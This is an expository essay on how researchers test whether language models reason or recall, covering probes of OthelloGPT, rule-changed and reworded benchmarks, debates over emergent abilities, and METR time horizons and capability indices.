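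For the causal test, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed to a different disc on one chosen square, and then let the model finish its prediction. If the model uses this representation, it should predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. Judged against that board, its predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the adjustment and 0.12 with it. The method also worked on boards that no legal game can reach, for which the model could not have memorised the legal moves. Errors on those boards fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

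Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. The model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with at most 75.0% with the colour labels. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a probe for colour has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of the two can do that. A linear probe may therefore score poorly only because the researchers described the property in the wrong terms.

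The new labels also made the intervention simpler. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg gave a disc to the other player by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations in each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly fewer than with the earlier method.

The board representation does not explain everything the model does. From about halfway through a game, the model often identified all the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the one where it represented the complete board correctly. By then there are few empty squares and many of them are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough to predict them. But changing the board representation late in the game also changed the predictions, which suggests that the model uses both the board and simpler cues.

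Later studies of how the model computes the board found evidence of many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One candidate rule in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* applies when a certain number of discs would flip in one direction before the line reaches an opposing disc on a particular square. The model may have a compact general method as well, but a collection of local rules looks more likely. Language models do arithmetic in a similar way, by combining many narrow rules. The probes could recover the board almost perfectly without revealing these rules, because they detect the result of a calculation and not its steps.

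The basic finding extends beyond one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, on Othello and recovered the board layout from them with up to 99% accuracy.

### When any algorithm fits

Flexible methods cause problems for causal tests too. Suppose researchers think a network adds by first computing a carry. They can train a mapping that converts the activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the carry. They then run the network on 47 + 85 and 42 + 85, copy those coordinates from the first run to the second, and convert the result back into activations. If the hypothesis is right, the answer to 42 + 85 should change from 127 to 137.

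Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The test then can't show which algorithm the network uses. One condition is that the activations preserve the input, and Nikolaou and colleagues later proved that this holds for trained transformers. A sufficiently flexible mapping can identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and produce new activations that make the network give that answer.

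The problem also arose in practice when Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences that introduce two people and end just before naming the one who receives something. They checked whether the models' internal activity matched an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. When the mapping between algorithm and activity was flexible, the algorithm perfectly fitted even models with random weights, which could not do the task. With linear mappings, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect fit.

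Allowing only linear mappings could miss things that models may represent in other ways, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled limit on a mapping's complexity. Testing on new cases helps. When they used different names for training and testing, the flexible mapping failed, so it had probably learned something about the particular names. The Othello result is less open to this objection, because adding a fixed direction for each square leaves little room for the researchers' method to perform the computation attributed to the model. Davies's account of tacit knowledge faces the same problem, since almost any network could seem to have the required causal structure if investigators could describe its activations in any way they liked.

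### A direction for reasoning and recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied these methods to the difference between reasoning and recalling facts. They took the activations at the end of each question and subtracted one average from another:

*r* = average activations for reasoning questions − average activations for memory questions

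A typical reasoning question asked for the value of (5 + 2) × 3, and a typical memory question asked for the capital of the USA. In models with 7 to 9 billion weights from four families, this direction separated the two kinds of question across several subjects and in both English and Chinese.

The separation was gradual. GPT-4o rated a broad set of exam questions from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning), and questions with higher ratings tended to lie further along the direction, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in a Llama model and 0.75 in a Mistral model. Programming tasks, which seem to need both memory and reasoning, fell near the middle.

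Hong and colleagues then pushed the activations along the direction for reasoning questions and the opposite way for memory questions. On the reasoning half of the exam, a Gemma model's score rose from 29.2% to 44.7%, but Mistral's rose only from 20.8% to 21.7%. On most of the other tests, the gains were a few points or less. In a separate test, they chose 184 questions that Llama had got wrong and whose activations lay on the unexpected side of the boundary. Pushing the activations towards the expected side raised accuracy from 0% to 21%, though accuracy on these questions could not have fallen.

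These results are good evidence that the direction affects the models' answers, but weaker evidence that it switches a model between two mechanisms, because the researchers chose which way to push the model's activity for each kind of question and tuned the strength of the push. The push might also change something else, such as how the model sets out its answer.

The direction might also reflect what the questions are about. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared 200 mathematics questions with 200 factual ones, matched for length, in a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights. A single direction classified 99.75% of them correctly, as well as a probe using all 1,024 activations in a layer. But a simple classifier using only the words in the questions reached 96%. A probe trained on random labels did no better than chance, which counts against memorisation, but the direction may still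 mostly detect mathematical vocabulary.

Nabi also examined a version of the model that had gone through reinforcement learning. A new probe could still separate the two groups almost perfectly, but the direction had changed. The cosine between the old and new directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles, averaged 0.45 across layers and fell to 0.17 in the middle of the network. Some of the change may be because many directions separate the groups about equally well. In the original model, the directions found by two different methods had an average cosine of 0.85, though the change after reinforcement learning was much larger than that difference.

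This matters for methods such as DiRL, which finds a direction before reinforcement learning and uses it as a fixed guide throughout. Nabi suggests re-estimating the direction during training. The study covers one small model and includes no interventions, so it doesn't show whether the new direction affects the model's answers, as the old one may have.

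## Whether success carries over to altered problems

Probing requires access to a model's activations, which outsiders rarely have for the leading commercial models. But anyone who can send a model questions can change a problem it gets right and see whether it still succeeds. Stored answers should not help with the new problem, while a general procedure should work about as well as before.

Real results usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose a model gets 95% of a set of published problems right but only 81% of the altered versions. Models of very different kinds could produce those scores:

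- *Memorisation.* The model has memorised three-quarters of the published answers and works out everything else by a method that succeeds 81% of the time.
- *A narrower procedure.* The model's method works as well as before on 85% of the altered problems but does not apply to the rest.
- *A harder problem.* The model has a general method that goes wrong on 5% of difficult steps. The published problems have one such step each, and the altered ones have four.

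Further tests can distinguish between these explanations, although the size of the drop cannot. If the model has memorised answers, they should help it only with problems from the published set. If it has learned a narrow procedure, it should fail on a recognisable kind of problem. If the altered problems are simply harder, it should do just as badly on unaltered problems of equal difficulty.

### Adding in base 9

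The best-known tests of this kind change a rule, for example by asking for addition in base 9, where digits run from 0 to 8 and each column is worth nine times the one to its right, instead of ten. To add 47 and 85, a person first adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three, so they write 3 and carry 1. Then 4 + 8 + 1 is thirteen, or one nine and four, so the answer is 143. The method is the same as in ordinary addition, but nearly every memorised sum that involves a carry is wrong.

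Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave four language models 1,000 two-digit addition problems in each of several bases, as one of 11 tasks in which they changed a familiar rule. GPT-4, working step by step, got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. To check whether GPT-4 had understood the instruction, they also asked it which number comes after a given one (in base 9, 18 is followed by 20). It got 90% of these right in base 9, so misunderstanding can explain only a small part of the drop.

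GPT-4 did better after seeing some worked examples:

| Base | No examples | 1 example | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 97.3% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 48.1% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 25.7% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 49.1% | 88.7% |

Familiarity explains the low score in base 9 better than extra difficulty does. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, but hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. The amount of carrying barely differs, since with random digits the units column produces a carry in about 44% of sums in base 8 or base 9 and 45% in base 10. GPT-4 must also have had a method it could adapt, not just a store of answers, because sixteen examples cannot supply the answers to 1,000 sums. That method seems to depend partly on the conditions in which the model learned it. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

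These figures describe a model from March 2023 and are weak evidence about current ones. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) also objects that changing the base tests only whether a model can follow a stated rule. A harder kind of question requires the model to infer a hidden fact first, such as working out a shop's discount from one bill and then calculating what a different order would have cost. On school mathematics, GPT-4o got 93.1% right when the question set a quantity to a new value, and 68.6% when it had to infer something hidden. Llama 3.3 70B scored 95.1% and 82.2%. These models could evidently recalculate after a stated change, though the questions were in ordinary base 10 and the models are no longer among the strongest.

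### Probable and improbable answers

Accuracy can also fall when the rule stays the same but the right answer is an unusual piece of text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted this from the fact that language models learn by predicting text. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was improbable. In the same line of research, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write 30 more often.

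It is tempting to conclude that GPT-4 was not counting at all, but a simple calculation suggests another possibility. Suppose a model combines its own working with the frequency of each number in ordinary text:

odds of 29 against 30 = odds from the working × odds from ordinary text

Suppose 30 is three times as common as 29. If the model's working cannot distinguish them, it will give 30 a probability of 75% even when the list has 29 letters. If the working favours 29 by 100 to 1, the model will give 29 a probability of 97%. On this account, the better the model's method, the less its output should depend on how common the answer is.

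McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1-preview, the first OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher task still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. But it performed far better than earlier models on unusual versions of a task. It correctly formed acronyms from the second letter of each word 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for the usual first letters.

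A difference reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. It also wrote many more tokens of reasoning for second-letter acronyms than for ordinary ones, even though its accuracy was almost identical. Newer models are much stronger than o1-preview, so these scores don't predict how they would do, but an effect that doesn't show in their accuracy could still show in how much reasoning they need.

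### Reworded school mathematics

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) ran a widely discussed test of altered problems in *GSM-Symbolic*. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. They then filled in each template 50 ways, making 5,000 new questions. For 21 of the 25 models tested, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the range for the new ones. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. The researchers suggested that the models were trying to reproduce steps from their training data rather than reasoning.

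GSM-Symbolic also points to how much scores varied between the 50 versions of its test. For Gemma 2 9B, the best and worst versions were more than 12 percentage points apart. This is weak evidence because chance alone could produce such a gap, so the variation mainly confirms that the model makes mistakes. If a model had an 85% chance of answering each question correctly, its best and worst scores on 50 tests of 100 questions each would typically differ by about 16 points.

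The drop has more than one cause. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main test on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new questions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals. When the researchers adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. With only 100 original questions, the test could easily miss a real drop of a few points, so the other 12 models' performance may also have dropped. But the larger numbers would have pushed every model's score in the same direction, which makes the agreement between 21 models less impressive.

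Długosz and colleagues then changed the format of the answers to find the cause of the drop, and the results differed between models. The drop disappeared for Phi-2 when it wrote a program and a computer did the arithmetic, which suggests that it could plan the solution but not always calculate it. For Gemma 2B, the drop disappeared when the model first listed the given quantities, perhaps because this helped it keep track of what each number referred to. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they could find no explanation except learned patterns. One benchmark had therefore detected a narrow procedure, a harder calculation and possibly some memorisation, each in different models.

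### The five small kiwis

Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops in accuracy when they added an irrelevant detail to the problems. In their example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but the models o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0% on questions of this kind.

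A rerun in March 2026 suggests that unclear questions caused much of this drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) uses a new set of 945, with distracting details written by Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy fell by about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then classified the added details as irrelevant in only 117 of the questions. For example, it did not count as irrelevant a remark that officials had later changed three of a basketball player's three-point baskets to two-pointers, since this could well change the total. On the remaining 117 questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost no more than two points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from chance.

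GPT-4o was one of the models in the original study, so progress since 2024 cannot explain why it lost so little. However, the rerun relied on a language model to judge which details were irrelevant, and it may have kept the ones that language models most easily ignore. A second model applied the same standard and kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, but the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. The kiwi question also seems clear, since small kiwis still count toward the total. The original drop probably came from both real mistakes and reasonable guesses about why the question mentioned the detail.

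### How models of 2025 do when the wording changes

Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025), in *MathRobust-LV*, rewrote 130 harder school-level problems four times each. They changed the story and the letters that stood for unknowns but kept the numbers the same, which avoided the problem of larger numbers. GPT-5's score fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, a difference equal to one question in the original set. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 96.1% to 96.4%. Most open models lost between two and six points, and one small model fell from 75.4% to 63.8%.

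Even careful rewriting can change a problem by accident. In one original question, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12, and their employer may move some of Nate's dogs to Denali. In the new version, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies, and Bob may give some of his to Alice. The answer key still gives 5. But a signed copy need not be a first edition, and if the gift leaves Alice's number of first editions unchanged, the answer is 8. A model that correctly solved the new question as literally written would be marked wrong.

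*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic to different degrees. Two 2025 models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, kept more than 80% of their original accuracy however heavily the questions were paraphrased, misspelled, reformatted or padded with irrelevant context. They did much worse when a question rested on an impossible premise. They and GPT-4o-mini objected to only 7% to 8% of these questions and usually did the arithmetic for the rest.

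This failure is hard to describe as retrieval, because probably nobody has published an answer to an impossible question. The models seem to have applied a procedure without checking whether it made sense. The instruction to return a number may have encouraged this, though the same models flagged more than 90% of questions that left out essential information.

### Testing for a coherent picture

A model could pass all these tests with many narrow procedures that happen to cover the questions. Some researchers have therefore tested whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models almost always proposed legal turns and usually found a valid route to the destination.

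A model with an accurate map should give the same options for continuing from a junction, whichever route led there. The models often failed this test. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' directions, it included streets that do not exist, some of them passing over other streets. These errors mattered in practice for a model trained on efficient routes, where forcing a detour at about one turn in a hundred cut the share of successful journeys from nearly all to about two-thirds. A model trained on random wandering did much better, presumably because its training routes were more varied.

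In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions accurately. Newton's law explains these orbits by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, so they trained the model further to predict the forces, which it did poorly. The formulas that best matched its predictions differed from Newton's law and varied between samples of solar systems.

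The street map is the stronger case, because the model's errors there affected the task it had learned. Predicting an orbit, by contrast, doesn't require knowledge of forces. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths accurately decades before Newton explained them, and a model that had found Kepler's rules would have a general procedure but still fail a test about forces. The changing formulas suggest that the orbit model had no single law of force, but not that it had merely memorised orbits. Both experiments also used models trained on one narrow kind of data, so they show what accurate prediction can conceal, but not how large language models fare.

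In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time, but the models, much like Ryle's stupid chess player, sometimes failed to apply what they had correctly explained. GPT-4o, for example, explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme.

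When models had defined a concept correctly, the reported failure rate was 55% for recognising examples of it and 40% for producing them. The 55% is twice the actual error rate. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no recognition questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing count as complete failure. The models classified nearly three-quarters of the examples correctly, which is still a poor result for concepts they had just defined, but it looks more like partial competence than a mere appearance of understanding.

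### The comparison with people

People also do worse when a problem looks unfamiliar. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. People find the puzzle easier when the rule is about under-age drinking than when it is about letters and numbers. They are also more likely to accept an invalid argument if they already believe its conclusion. Language models show similar effects. If such mistakes don't prove that people cannot reason, they don't prove it of models either.

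Comparing models with people has limits, because similar mistakes can have different causes. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would manage base 9 given enough time, in which case their early mistakes would be failures of performance rather than competence. Worked examples improved GPT-4's results in base 9 but did not bring them up to its results in base 10. A person who defines a rhyme scheme correctly can nearly always recognise one, so a few questions are enough to test their understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that the same questions are much less informative about a system that can define a concept without being able to apply it.

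Millière and Buckner recommend combining well-controlled questions with evidence about the mechanisms inside the model. Behaviour alone is inconclusive, since a high score may be a coincidence and a low one may come from an ambiguous question or strict marking.

### A problem with no published solution

A model that solves an altered problem may have matched it to a similar one that somebody had already solved. This is harder to argue when the problem was previously unsolved. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Harmonic's Aristotle produced a computer-checked proof settling Erdős problem 728, a question about when one product of factorials divides another. The mathematician Terence Tao described the problem as solved more or less autonomously by AI, with no earlier solution known in the literature.

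A store of answers cannot contain a proof that nobody has written, so the systems had to assemble a sequence of steps that was new as a whole. The proof checker confirmed that each step followed. This is better evidence of a procedure than any score on reworded school problems, because it doesn't depend on guessing what was in the training data.

It leaves open how general the procedure was. Tao noted that mathematicians had proved similar results by similar methods, so the systems may have recalled most of the ingredients and only had to work out how to combine them. A human mathematician might well have done the same. A proof also doesn't show how many failed attempts came before it. A system with a 1% chance of finding a proof on each attempt would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one in 500 independent attempts, if a checker could reject the failures. A single solved problem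 can therefore show that a system can produce something new, but its reliability has to be measured by how often it succeeds across many such problems.

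## Whether competence grows by degrees or in steps

Language models usually succeed more often as developers give them more weights, data and computation. On most tasks the improvement is gradual, but on some it has looked sudden. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes one such case, in which models added three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The largest model might have learned a method that the others lacked, or it might just have made fewer slips.

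### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

Wei and colleagues' *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Accuracy stays near chance until models reach some size, then rises well above it, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from smaller models. The paper accepts that many other abilities improve smoothly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) objects that this definition describes the shape of a graph and ignores what happens inside the model. If developers had built only very large models, nobody would have seen small ones fail, and the same abilities would not have been called emergent.

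In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps might come from the way researchers keep score. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, accuracy gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right, while the probability a model gives to each correct token improves smoothly with scale. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must go right, and that a mistake in one doesn't affect the others:

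| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Going from 90% to 99% on each step multiplies the number of complete successes by almost seven.

The same reasoning makes the rise in accuracy on three-digit sums look much less dramatic. If every answer had three digits and a model got each digit right independently, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% on whole answers would correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% on single digits. Single-digit accuracy would then rise by about 19 percentage points per doubling of the number of weights between the first two models, and by about 13 between the last two. These figures are rough, because some answers have four digits and real errors are unlikely to be independent.

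The jump still matters to anyone using the model, because a sum with even one wrong digit is wrong. But it is no reason to think that the largest model adds differently from the smaller ones.

### Jumps that remain under smooth metrics

Du and colleagues argue in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that a smooth metric can also hide a real jump. Other researchers had scored multiple-choice questions by the probability of the correct option and found smooth improvement on almost every task. But a model can raise that probability just by learning what answers usually look like, which makes the wrong options more probable too. Du and colleagues think the metric should measure whether a model can distinguish the right option from the wrong ones.

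They have a similar complaint about the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth. Take a test with four options per question, each correct equally often. A model that always gives the first option 100% averages 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model looks twice as good, although neither has learned anything about which answers are right.

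Du and colleagues found that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their pre-training loss fell below a threshold, even when they were scored with a continuous metric. The choice of metric therefore can't explain every jump in performance.

Some of the remaining jumps may come from averaging scores on easy and hard questions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on easy questions first rose and then fell, while scores on hard questions first fell and then rose. These trends roughly cancelled out until scores on easy questions began to rise again. Both groups were then improving, so the overall score rose sharply. Wu and Lo used this pattern to predict where a jump would occur and how models would perform beyond it.

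*Large Language Models and Emergence* mentions that a model's score on a task could also rise without the model learning anything new about the task itself, either because larger models make better use of examples in a prompt or because post-training improves how well models follow instructions.

### Many small steps

If gradual improvement can look like a jump, many jumps can also look like gradual improvement. Michaud and colleagues built a theory on this idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) summarises its three hypotheses:

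- A network learns many discrete computations, called quanta, that help it predict.
- It learns the most useful quanta first.
- The frequency with which it can use a quantum falls as a power law in the quantum's rank.

The theory treats each quantum as either fully learned or not learned at all. The first quanta might include common grammar, while one far down the list might be a fact about a single small town.

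The smooth curve follows from a short calculation, which *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also sets out. Let *p*ₖ be the frequency of the quantum with rank *k*:

*p*ₖ ∝ 1/*k*^(1 + α)

Assume that a missing quantum costs the same extra loss whenever the model needs it. A model that has learned the first *n* quanta still pays for all the rest, so its avoidable loss is proportional to the sum of *p*ₖ over every *k* above *n*, which is roughly 1/*n*^α. If each quantum takes up the same number of weights, *n* grows in proportion to the number of weights *N*:

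avoidable loss ∝ 1/*N*^α

With a limited amount of text, the model can learn only the quanta that appear often enough. If it needs a fixed number of examples of each, then *D* × *p*ₙ is constant for the rarest one it can learn, where *D* is the amount of text. That gives:

avoidable loss ∝ 1/*D*^(α/(1 + α))

With α = 0.5, halving the avoidable loss takes four times as many weights, or eight times as much text if the model already has more than enough weights. The text has to be new, because training on the same text again can't add rare skills that the text lacks.

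The result is a smooth curve, even though each skill is learned in a single step. A simpler example shows why the curve cannot show whether competence grows by degrees or in steps. Suppose two families of ten models take a test with 100 questions on each of ten skills. In the first family, the fifth model has mastered five skills and gets everything else wrong, the sixth has mastered six, and so on. In the second, the fifth model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the sixth a 60% chance, and so on. Both families average 10%, 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%.

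An examiner could distinguish the two families by scoring each skill separately. The fifth model of the first family would score 100% on five skills and 0% on the other five, while its counterpart in the second family would score about 50% on all ten. The examiner could also ask each question six times. The model from the first family would get the same result all six times on every question, while its counterpart would do this on only about 3% of questions.

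### Evidence for quanta

Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of many small tasks, some much more common than others. Training on it produced the pattern the theory describes, in which many sudden improvements average out to a smooth curve. They also developed a way to find candidate quanta from the internal structure of a trained model, and used it to list many skills in a small language model. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), later work measured language models' loss separately on different groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

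Michaud and colleagues have doubts about their own theory because language models seem to improve gradually on most individual tasks, not just on average. The theory can explain this if each task depends on many quanta, but they acknowledge that it might be simpler to treat the underlying process as smooth. That explanation also makes the theory hard to test, because the theory can fit any smooth curve if the quanta are small enough.

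*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory accurately predicts how loss falls as models get larger, but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. A rival "domino" model, in which finishing one skill allows the next to start, better predicts the effect of more training steps. For some distributions of skills, however, both the theory and the domino model wrongly predict that larger models would have no advantage.

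A skill can also develop gradually even if it affects the score all at once. Nanda and colleagues trained a network to do modular addition, and its accuracy on new sums jumped suddenly, but the procedure had already been forming for thousands of passes through the training data.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Examiners of people have long had to compare candidates who sat different tests. Their usual solution, item response theory, places candidates and questions on the same scale:

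probability of success = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ability − difficulty)))

The constant β determines how sharply the chance of success changes with the gap between ability and difficulty. If the gap is zero, the chance of success is 50%. With β = 1, it is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 12% when it is two units below. From a table of who succeeded at which tasks, a statistician finds the abilities and difficulties that make those results most probable. The scale has no natural zero, because adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged.

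This measures graded competence directly. It also turns the dispute about sudden abilities into a question about β, because a high β means that a small gain in ability takes a model from almost certain failure to almost certain success.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. AI models then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, and the model's time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the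 model can work. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β). METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

A model with a 50% horizon of four hours and β = 1 should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. It should reach 99% reliability only on tasks under two and a half minutes long.

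Real models can have flatter curves. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. The same model can therefore seem capable or unreliable, depending on the success rate someone needs. METR later corrected a mistake in its fitting method, so its current estimates differ from these.

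Horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which is a doubling about every 4.7 months. But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the collection. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

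In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

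### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one scale. It does not relate ability to any measure outside the tests, such as how long people take to complete a task.

Models can be compared even if they haven't all taken the same tests. Suppose an old model scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a hard one. With β = 1, the two benchmarks differ in difficulty by 2.2 units. If a new model scores 80% on the hard benchmark, its ability is 1.4 units above the old model's, and it should score about 97% on the easy one, which it has never taken. A chain of overlapping benchmarks can be used to compare models released years apart, even after the newest ones get nearly everything right on the oldest tests.

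*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on the index in November 2026.

### Where the scales mislead

A single score can hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But the rate varied widely with the type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. METR itself expects time horizons for economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's index.

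The time a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and compared it with the time people took. Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

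Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability itself and found that, after rescaling, it matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore track ability better than it tracks how long a task each model can do. Nguyen and Fithian also caution that the relation between time and difficulty might flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than those METR had tested at the time.

The human times are uncertain too. METR had no valid measurements for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, since an error that affects all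 tasks alike moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

Witkin makes a more basic criticism in *Against the METR graph*: the tasks are unrealistic, and the human sample is small and biased. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that models do worse on messier ones. These problems limit what we can infer about jobs from a model's time horizon, but they don't undermine the finding that newer models complete longer tasks of this kind.

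Equal gains on either scale don't necessarily mean equal improvements in capability, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*. A higher score is usually evidence that a model is better, but the size of the difference doesn't show how much better. If a model's accuracy on each step of the 20-step task rises from 90% to 99%, its single-step score improves by a tenth, while its success rate on the complete task rises nearly sevenfold. Whether progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on which score someone plots.

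### What repeated attempts reveal

A fitted curve also describes success without explaining it. On a scale with the same β for every question, models that answer the same questions and get the same total score are assigned the same ability. The misprinted addition table and the program with an unreliable carrying step both score 92%, so the scale would not distinguish them.

Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. METR reports that GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, it would have got the same result six times in a row on only about 3% of them.

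Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across all 26 models. If attempts were independent and succeeded with the probability given by the standard curve, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would have been all successes or all failures. In fact, 83% were. In this respect, the models are closer to the imaginary family that has mastered some skills completely than to the one that is equally unreliable at everything.

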